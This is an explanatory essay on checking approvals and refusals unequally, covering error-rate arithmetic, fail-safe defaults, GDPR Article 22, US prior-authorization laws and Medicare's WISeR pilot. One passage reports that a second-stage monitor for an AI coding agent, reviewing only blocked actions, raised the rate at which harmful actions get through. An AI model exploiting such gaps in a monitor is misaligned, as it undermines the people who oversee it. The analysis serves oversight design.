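# One-sided oversight: checking approvals and refusals differently

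## Permissive errors, restrictive errors and one-sided checks

One-sided oversight is the practice of checking one kind of decision, approvals or refusals, much more closely than the other. It can apply to any person, office or program whose job is to approve or refuse things, such as a bank clearing card payments, a patent office, a criminal court, a radiologist reading scans, or software that vets the actions of an AI agent. Each can approve something it should have refused or refuse something it should have approved, yet many institutions build their appeals, audits and statistics around only one of these errors.

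When someone pays by card, the bank's software approves or declines the payment. If it approves a thief's payment, it makes a permissive error, which means it allows something it should have refused. If it declines the cardholder's own payment, it makes a restrictive error, which means it refuses something it should have allowed. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases (here, fraudulent payments) that a check lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable cases that it refuses. Because these rates have different denominators, a low false-block rate can produce more errors than a high miss rate when harmful cases are rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a miss rate of 50% produces 50 permissive errors per 100,000 payments, while a false-block rate of 1% produces 999 restrictive errors.

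Many sources use the terms "false negative" and "false positive" instead, or "Type I" and "Type II" error, but what those labels mean depends on what a test is meant to detect. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) uses "Type I" for rejecting a good project. A statistician running a drug trial normally uses it for concluding that a useless drug works, which is a permissive error. The table below puts the cases in common terms.

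| Case | "Approve" means | Permissive error | Restrictive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions about people | accepting an application | accepting someone unqualified | rejecting someone qualified |
| Health insurance | paying for a treatment | paying for unnecessary care | denying necessary care |
| Loans and bail | lending; releasing before trial | lending to someone who defaults; releasing someone who flees | refusing someone who would have repaid; jailing someone who would have returned |
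| Drug approval | letting a drug onto the market | approving a harmful or useless drug | rejecting or delaying a good one |
| Patents | granting the patent | granting an invalid patent | denying a valid claim |
| Cancer screening | sending a person home without further tests | reading a cancer as normal | recalling a healthy person |
| Online takedowns | leaving material up | leaving unlawful material up | removing lawful material |
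| Chatbots | answering the request | giving a harmful answer | refusing a harmless request |
| Coding agents | letting an action run | running a harmful action | blocking a safe action |

### The threshold rule

Suppose a permissive error costs P, a restrictive error costs R, and a correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the case at hand is harmful. Allowing it then costs p × P on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × R. Allowing is the cheaper choice when

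pP < (1 − p)R, which rearranges to p < R/(R + P).

With P = 99 and R = 1, the threshold is 1%, so the right policy is to refuse a case that is 98% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio P/R affects the threshold. This ratio is the number of restrictive errors that together are as bad as one permissive error. The threshold is 50% when the ratio is 1 and 10% when it is 9.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. P and R are then how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same case. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank earns 2% of an honest payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Declining an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and declining a thief gains $20. For a $1,000 payment, P is $1,020 and R is $40, so the threshold is 3.8%. For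 a $50 payment, it is 23%. The bank should therefore decline a $1,000 payment with a 5% risk of fraud and approve a $50 payment with the same risk.

The rule works only if the estimate of p is accurate. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type of statistical model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and advises finding the threshold by experiment. This requires cases with known outcomes on both sides of the threshold.

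### Unequal thresholds, second looks and measurement

People who defend one-sided oversight usually point out that one error is worse than the other. Even if this is true, it remains unclear whether it supports an unequal threshold, an unequal second look (a further review that can confirm or reverse a decision), or unequal measurement of the errors.

Criminal trials show how easily these are confused with one another. If an acquittal counts as approval, then convicting an innocent person is the restrictive error, and the law treats it as the worse one. The demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt is an unequal threshold. The United States adds an unequal second look, since defendants can appeal convictions while prosecutors have hardly any right to appeal acquittals. Neither rule determines whether anyone estimates how often each kind of verdict is wrong.

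The argument for a high standard of proof does not automatically justify one-sided appeals. Khanna (2001), in *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?*, argues that prosecutors who get only one attempt may spend more on the trial, which can sometimes raise the chance of a false conviction. Khanna expects such effects to be small and looks for better justifications, such as restraining politically motivated prosecutions. Laudan (2012), in *Double Jeopardy and False Acquittals*, is much more critical and regards one-sided appeals as probably the largest source of avoidable error in the judicial system. *Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* (2015) takes a middle position and favours correcting both kinds of error, with some preference for correcting wrongful convictions. This position seems better. If wrongful convictions do more harm than false acquittals, that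 is a reason to give them more weight, but giving false acquittals no weight at all needs further argument.

The same goes for measurement. Suppose a check handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 are harmful, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 10%. It makes 10 permissive errors and 980 restrictive ones. If each permissive error does 99 times as much harm as a restrictive one, the permissive errors do 990 units of harm and the restrictive errors do 980. An overseer who counts only the permissive errors, because each is so much worse, misses about half of the harm. Worse, that overseer cannot tell whether the threshold is too strict, because every tightening looks like an improvement and a check that refused everything would get a perfect score.

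Counting only restrictive errors creates the opposite pressure. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, models public offices overseen mainly through complaints from the people they serve. Only people wrongly denied a benefit have a reason to complain, not those wrongly granted one, so officials are tempted to give in to demands they should refuse. In the model, offices counter this by ignoring some legitimate complaints and delaying decisions too long. These responses also do harm, and they arise because complaints reveal only one kind of error.

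When one kind of error does more harm, it can justify more effort in measuring, such as a larger sample. Leaving either kind unmeasured makes sense only if no plausible finding would change the policy, or if measuring it would take more resources than a better policy could save. Sometimes measurement is difficult because feedback is one-sided, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Where reviewers can establish the right answer afterwards, a random audit of decisions that would otherwise go unreviewed can estimate the missing error rate with modest effort.

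### What a second look does to both errors

Let the first check have false-block rate a and miss rate m, and let a reviewer re-examine every refusal and no approvals. The reviewer reverses a share r of the wrongful refusals and a share s of the rightful ones. Among acceptable cases, a share a reaches the reviewer, and a fraction 1 − r of those stay refused. Among harmful cases, a share m has already slipped through, the remaining 1 − m reach the reviewer, and a fraction s of those now get through too. The final rates are:

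- false-block rate: a(1 − r)
- miss rate: m + (1 − m)s

So a second look at refusals can lower the false-block rate but can never lower the miss rate, and it raises the miss rate whenever the reviewer releases any harmful case at all. The mirror arrangement re-examines approvals only. If that reviewer stops a share u of the wrongful approvals and a share v of the rightful ones, the final rates are:

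- miss rate: m(1 − u)
- false-block rate: a + (1 − a)v

As an invented example, take the same 10,000 cases and a reviewer who would pass 80% of the acceptable cases and 10% of the harmful ones, whether they were first approved or refused. Then r = 80% and s = 10% for refusals, and u = 90% and v = 20% for approvals.

| Arrangement | False-block rate | Restrictive errors | Miss rate | Permissive errors |
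|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 10% | 980 | 5% | 10 |
| Second look at refusals | 2% | 196 | 14.5% | 29 |
| Second look at approvals | 28% | 2,744 | 0.5% | 1 |

Reviewing refusals removes 784 restrictive errors and adds 19 permissive ones, which is worthwhile if the cost ratio is below about 41. Reviewing approvals removes 9 permissive errors and adds 1,764 restrictive ones, which is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 196. At a ratio of 99, both reviews do more harm than good, even without counting the reviewer's pay. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same pattern in a real system. A second stage that re-examines only blocked actions cuts an AI coding agent's false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

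Medicine has a way out of this difficulty. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease that bound the usefulness of a further test. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and only in between is the test worth doing. For the reviewer in the example, at a cost ratio of 99 and with the review itself free, the band runs from about 0.2% to 7.5%. The cases that the first check refused have an average probability of harm of 16%, and those it approved have an average of 0.1%, so both piles lie, on average, outside the band. The reviewer would do more good looking at close calls from both piles, those somewhat above the 1% threshold and those somewhat below it. (This assumes the reviewer is as accurate on close calls as on easy ones, which is generous.)

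Sah and Stiglitz formally analyzed whether approvals or rejections should get a second look. In their model, two equally able people judge projects independently and tell each other only yes or no. In a polyarchy, either person can accept a project, so each rejection by one gets a second look from the other. In a hierarchy, both must approve, so approvals get the second look. If each reviewer has false-block rate a and miss rate m, the polyarchy lowers the false-block rate to a² and raises the miss rate to 2m − m². The hierarchy raises the false-block rate to 2a − a² and lowers the miss rate to m². When good projects as a group have as much to gain as bad projects have to lose, the hierarchy is better exactly when m is greater than a, so the second look should go to the side where a single reviewer errs more often. Their formulas also imply that a second look in the wrong direction loses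 exactly as much as one in the right direction gains, which makes it worse than no second look.

Repetition strengthens the drift. As the number of people who can approve a project grows, the model's probability of acceptance approaches one, whether the project is good or bad. If each review of the refusals releases 10% of the harmful cases still held back, ten reviews release about 65% of those originally held back. Such a system benefits anyone who can easily keep resubmitting a bad case.

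Requiring joint approval and also giving rejected projects a second chance can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a single reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If two such reviewers must both approve a project, and the projects they reject go to a second, independent pair under the same rule, 87% of good projects and 8% of bad ones pass. Sah and Stiglitz show that adding enough layers of this kind brings screening close to perfect, and that the only limit is the cost of the reviewers. Their result assumes that reviewers make errors independently, but reviewers who share the same training or the same incomplete file will tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

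### Refusing by default

In computer security, the standing rule is to refuse requests that nobody has considered in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder included this rule, under the name "fail-safe defaults", in their 1975 list of design principles for protecting information in computers. A system that follows it refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. In terms of the threshold rule, the system treats an unknown probability of harm as if it were above the threshold.

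Their argument is partly about detection. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to end in a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to end in access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Refusing by default therefore makes mistakes more likely to be noticed. This works well for an employee locked out of a file, who will soon ring the help desk, but less well when the person refused does not know that the refusal was a mistake or has nobody to tell.

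The rule also assumes that refusing access does little harm. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, traces this to an unstated premise that the purpose of the system is to use information. A user who is refused more information is no worse off than before, so "denied access" is a safe state. The premise fails for software that controls physical objects. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, a flood of hostile internet traffic cut heating controllers off from the network, and they rebooted repeatedly to restore the connection until the heating shut down. After a freezing week, people got the heating working again by disconnecting the controllers by hand and reconnecting them behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access, and interprets the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash as such a case,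 in which pilots tried and failed to override faulty anti-stall software.

An emergency exit handles the problem by having a different default for each side of the door. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the rule with a shop's emergency exit, which insiders can use to leave in an emergency but outsiders cannot use to enter. Keeping a stranger out does little harm, but a customer kept in during a fire could die. Massacci complains that a US government catalogue of security measures requires organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed without telling them how to choose. The threshold rule is at least a start. If refusing a householder's override in a Finnish winter does as much damage as admitting an intruder, the threshold is 50%, and a controller's refusal of every unrecognised request is justified only by evidence that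 most of them are hostile.

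## Data-protection law: safeguards against automated refusals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the decisions that software can make about people without human involvement. It applies to both approvals and refusals, but most of its protections are useful only to people who have been refused. Some related laws apply only to refusals.

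### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), identified three conditions that must all hold before the article applies:

- There is a decision. The Court reads the word broadly, so that it can include the calculation of a credit score.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
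- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee simply approves whatever the software recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) quotes guidance from European regulators that human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". Green also points out that nobody has defined "meaningful" precisely.

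If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person affected never objects. It is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

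Suppose a lender automates all its loan decisions under the contract exception. Granting a loan creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so successful applicants have the same right to human intervention as unsuccessful ones. But hardly anyone who has just got a loan will ask a person to reconsider it. Almost all the decisions that people review will therefore be refusals, although the wording of Article 22 doesn't limit the right to them.

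### Laws that single out refusals

German law explicitly treats approvals and refusals differently. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives in English, adds two exceptions to Article 22 for decisions under insurance contracts. One applies whenever the insurer has granted the person's request. The other applies when the insurer follows binding rules on payment for medical treatment, but if it does not grant the request in full, the person can obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The insurer must tell the person about these rights no later than when it notifies them that the request will not be granted in full.

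Suppose a policyholder submits a €400 bill for physiotherapy. If the software pays it in full, no human needs to look at the claim, but if it pays only €250, the policyholder can insist that somebody does. The same idea appeared in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. The directive allowed automated decisions about contracts if the organisation had satisfied the person's request or had suitable safeguards in place.

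Police forces and prosecutors in the EU come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 prohibits automated decisions that produce "an adverse legal effect" or significantly affect the person, unless the law authorises them with safeguards that include human intervention. The word "adverse" excludes favourable legal effects, such as the dropping of a charge. But it applies only to legal effects, so the article might still cover a favourable decision that significantly affects the person, though it is hard to see who would invoke it.

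In the United States, the main safeguard in lending is the applicant's right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes "adverse action" on an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for reasons, whether a human or a computer made the decision. If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, so the applicant can check the report for mistakes. Neither law requires anyone to reconsider the application, and lenders don't have to give reasons for approvals.

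### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, the company at the centre of *OQ v Land Hessen*, sells German lenders scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, based on negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to an administrative court, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score was itself a decision under Article 22.

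In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If only the lender's answer counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

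The judgment extended Article 22 to companies that supply scores and leave the final decision to others. Such scoring is now unlawful unless an exception covers it. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant section regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The judgment also makes token human involvement less useful to lenders, because Article 22 still covers the score itself when a bank employee sees a low score and clicks "refuse".

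Although the case began with a refusal, the ruling concerns a step that comes before the outcome is known. The Court also said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require sound statistical methods and measures to minimise the risk of errors. Scores that are too high and scores that are too low are both errors, so an organisation that took this duty literally would have to look for both. The individual rights, however, still depend on someone having a reason to use them. According to a briefing on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the Court confirmed in a 2025 follow-up case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of an automated decision. That case also began with a refusal, this time of a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

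### Proposed changes in the EU and a new law in the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objects to a change in the contract exception. On a strict reading of the current exception, a lender cannot call automation "necessary" if its staff could process the applications. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary even then.

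The member states accepted only part of this. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but adopts the looser test of necessity. A June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree on a final text.

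The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has already changed its version. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. According to another briefing on the Chambers website, the restriction now covers only significant decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data. Organisations can automate significant decisions based on other data if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

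This makes the British system more one-sided, even though the new articles do not single out refusals. The old prohibition restrained automated approvals as much as automated refusals, because it applied whether or not anyone complained. For most data, only a set of rights remains, which people use when they are unhappy with a decision.

### The argument from who can complain

A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, who knows about it and has a reason to complain, whereas a wrongful approval usually harms the organisation that made it. A lender may lose its money, for example, or an insurer may pay a claim it did not owe. Organisations therefore have a motive to look for wrongful approvals, and the law can concentrate on the errors they would otherwise ignore. Public bodies may have a weaker motive because they spend other people's money, but many have fraud units. The GDPR's preamble also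 lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which the law may authorise automated decisions.

Complaints also help reviewers find wrongful refusals. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and that 30% of the wrongly refused complain but only 5% of the rightly refused. The lender receives 100 complaints, of which 60 are justified. If it reviewed 100 refusals at random, it would find about 20 errors. Reviewing complaints finds three times as many because applicants have information about themselves that the software lacks. But the 140 wrongly refused people who don't complain get no remedy, and they will disproportionately be people who do not know their rights or lack the time to pursue them.

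The argument works well for ordinary lending and insurance, where the organisation itself loses money if it approves the wrong person. It is much weaker when an approval harms a third party. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or release them to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. A suspect wrongly rated high-risk would have had reason to complain, but the person harmed by a wrong low-risk rating would be a future victim, who had no part in the decision and might never learn of it.

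England's 2020 school grades were changed after complaints that came from only one side. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. These students protested, while students whose grades were too high had no reason to. The government then gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. This corrected many restrictive errors, but it corrected no permissive ones and added some where teachers had been too optimistic. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Applicants from other years were among those disadvantaged, because they competed for university places with less generous grades.

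An approval can also be bad for the person who receives it. A lender might offer a loan at 19% interest to someone who should have qualified for 9%, and the borrower will seldom complain because they don't know what rate to expect. US law deals with this only in part. A counteroffer with worse terms than the applicant requested counts as adverse action unless the applicant accepts it. Since 2011 a separate rule has required lenders that use credit reports either to warn borrowers who get materially worse terms than others or to give applicants their credit scores. Section 37 handles the simplest version of the problem by giving people rights whenever an insurer does not grant a treatment claim in full. If a law protects people only from outright refusal, a lender can make a poor offer instead and owe no explanation if the applicant accepts it.

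In medicine, a favourable answer can be the dangerous one. The EDPS describes Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was part of a British NHS service. In 2018 the healthcare regulator raised concerns that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions, including heart attacks. Patients who are falsely reassured have no reason to ask for a second assessment, even though they need one.

Complaints about refusals are also a poor way to detect unequal generosity. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants who all fall just short of a lender's requirements. The software approves 40 people from one group and 5 from the other. A reviewer who checks the 95 refusals in the second group will uphold every one, because each is correct by the lender's own rules. The unfairness appears only when someone compares approvals across the two groups, which an individual applicant cannot do, even with a right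 to human intervention in their own case. The GDPR's preamble calls for measures against discriminatory effects, but an organisation has to examine its approvals as well as its refusals to carry them out.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

A right to human intervention offers little protection if the human cannot tell wrong decisions from right ones. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence is against these policies. People tend to follow incorrect algorithmic advice and overrule correct advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice about whether to release defendants before trial, but typically make worse decisions when they do.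 They frequently overrule recommendations to release, which raises detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Both examples involve restrictive errors. The officers placed too much trust in matches that could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and the judges detained people whom the algorithm would have released. Article 22 relies on humans to correct automated decisions that are too harsh, but here the humans either failed to do so or made the outcome harsher.

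Green applies this evidence to reviews that follow a complaint and expects them to do little good, which seems too pessimistic. The judges and police officers worked alongside an algorithm, whereas a complaint reviewer also hears from the person affected. The complainant may point out that a debt on file belongs to someone else or that they have since found a job. A reviewer with new facts has a better chance of improving a decision than one who only second-guesses a score. Green also mentions an exception, a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

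Green's procedural objections are harder to answer. Under the right to human intervention, people must request a review after the decision has already harmed them. Many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and the remedy can be slow. Green would therefore shift the burden to government agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm's use in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. The evidence about oversight could cover wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, at least where someone can establish the right answer.

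The EDPS paper is similarly sceptical of human oversight in its usual form, but it concentrates on the conditions in which reviewers work. They may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. A system's errors can also mislead experts. In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises treating the system as if it made the decisions on its own. The CJEU had taken a similar approach to SCHUFA's scores.

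Office routines can bias a review further. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a later EDPS checklist, notes that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. When the system has refused an application, this favours upholding the refusal, which defeats the purpose of the safeguard.

The number of overrides does not show whether reviewers are doing their job. DLA Piper observes that a system with almost no overrides may be excellent, or its reviewers may be trusting it too much. Successful appeals are more informative, but they reveal errors only among people who complained. An organisation that cannot count on complaints to reveal mistaken approvals needs to audit a random sample of its approvals, and none of these individual rights provides such an audit.

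## Health insurance: a clinician must sign the denial but not the approval

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people ask for a human reviewer after software has refused them. Some American health-insurance rules require a clinician to agree to a denial before the insurer issues it, so the patient doesn't have to complain or even know that the insurer uses software. Most of these rules let software approve treatment on its own.

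These requirements apply mainly to prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. The doctor sends a request with supporting records, and a reviewer compares it with the insurer's coverage rules. Many decisions depend on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition calls for the treatment. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health-policy institute, notes that prior authorization can steer patients away from unnecessary treatments but can also delay or prevent necessary ones.

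### California's SB 1120 and similar laws

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the bill (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*), only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. A separate clause on requests that "health plan personnel" approve does not mention a licence. The law also forbids software to "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). It contains no matching ban on software that approves care.

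Some lawyers interpret the law more broadly. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, write that a clinician must make any determination of medical necessity, including one that leads to an approval. The narrower reading fits better with the clause on plan personnel. It also fits the bill's stated purpose, which the office of its author in the California State Senate said was to have clinicians make denials, delays and modifications. The bill's sponsor, the California Medical Association, represents about 50,000 physicians. Doctors earn money when insurers approve their requests, so they had little reason to ask for a check on approvals.

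Texas, Maryland, Nebraska and Arizona passed similar laws in 2025, and two of them took effect in 2026. All four restrict denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals.

| Law | In force from | Rule for denials on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make the decision, even in part |
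| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | Software may not be the sole basis |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can let software recommend a denial and have an employee agree. Arizona's comes closest to regulating the quality of the review, since the medical director must also exercise independent judgment. Federal rules, rather than these state laws, govern Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own health insurance for older and disabled people.

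### Why insurers' denials need more checking

A health insurer that denies a valid request saves the price of the treatment, at least until the patient needs something more expensive, whereas a lender loses interest when it turns away a good borrower. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so they generally keep what they don't spend on care. Because wrongful denials save insurers money unless somebody contests them, there is a stronger reason for legal checks on denials in health insurance than in lending.

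The cost of a doctor's signature does little to discourage denials. If a doctor who earns $150 an hour spends ten minutes on a request for a $400 scan, the review costs $25 and a denial saves the insurer $400. The requirement protects patients only if the doctor finds and reverses wrongful denials.

The argument is weaker in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors for each service and they earn more by providing more. The regional contractors that normally process claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they neither gain from denying a valid claim nor lose from paying a bad one. A wrongful approval can injure the patient as well as waste money, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cites evidence of both in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). By one estimate,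 traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. A 2019 study estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

Whether a human should also check approvals depends on how expensive the treatment is. Suppose a clinician's review costs $50 and catches 80% of the useless or fraudulent requests that software would approve. Reviewing every approval then saves money if more than about 6% of them are bad for a $1,000 treatment, or more than about 0.3% for a $20,000 treatment. This calculation ignores the harm the treatment may do, which strengthens the case for review, and the valid requests the clinician may wrongly stop, which weaken it. Automatic approval is therefore reasonable for cheap, rarely abused services, but much harder to defend for expensive ones that attract fraud.

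### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for very little. In 2023, it applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers mainly outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

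A doctor in these states can request authorization before treating a patient or treat first and then submit a claim. If the doctor requests authorization, software can approve the request by itself, but a human clinician must review every denial. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. If the doctor treats first, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so both approvals and denials get human review.

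The vendors earn money from denials and nothing from approvals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a denied request starts from the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that region. CMS subtracts a discount for claims that the regular contractors would have denied anyway, pays the vendor a percentage of the rest and adjusts the result for accuracy and speed. Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that this percentage can reach 20%. At that rate, a vendor would earn $194 for denying a $1,000 service with a 3% discount, before the adjustment for accuracy and speed.

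CMS cites as safeguards that it pays the vendor only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and that the vendor bears the cost of every further review. It also pays nothing if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and it audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. These measures make a wrongful denial unprofitable if the doctor persists, but if the doctor gives up, the vendor keeps the $194 unless an audit leads CMS to reduce the vendor's pay. Appealing is also hard, because the doctor must first provide the treatment despite the denial, bill for it and have the claim refused, so no appeal is possible if the patient goes without the treatment.

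Unlimited resubmission can also lead to wrongful approvals. A dishonest provider can revise the paperwork until the software accepts it, and no clinician has to see the version that passes. The vendor's interest in denials gives it a reason to prevent this, but CMS is considering an exemption for providers with at least 90% of their requests approved. A provider could earn the exemption with honest requests and then abuse it until a periodic check of claims detected the abuse.

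The first study of WISeR shows that the pilot reduced treatment, but not whether the lost treatment was useful. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown compared health records from the pilot states with those from the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* reports that, relative to the trend elsewhere, steroid injections fell 15% in the first six months and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which suggests that the pilot caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, treats the result as a reduction in low-value care, but the study's lead author, Hannah Neprash,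 says the team cannot yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary".

Administrative failures may explain part of the early drop. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. New Jersey's vendor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Ohio's vendor had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal. CMS told Washington's vendor that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The vendors that replied blamed a rushed start and technical problems.

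The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Terzo reports that earlier records from the same case showed two vendors denied 5,944 requests in three months. Assessing their accuracy would also require the total number of requests and an independent judgment of which denials were wrong.

When an earlier Medicare programme required prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, evaluators tracked patients' emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths and found no adverse effect. CMS plans to monitor similar outcomes in the WISeR pilot, but the pilot may end before there is enough data to judge its effect. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026, and some members of Congress want to cut off its funding.

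### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization far more, and the success rate of their appeals looks alarming. In the latest figures, from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by the health-policy research organisation KFF, insurers received nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) at least in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded fully or partly.

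The reversal rate of about 80% applies only to denials that were appealed. Appeals reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the denials, so the reversal rate provides no direct evidence about them. As with complaints about loans, people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials are a biased sample.

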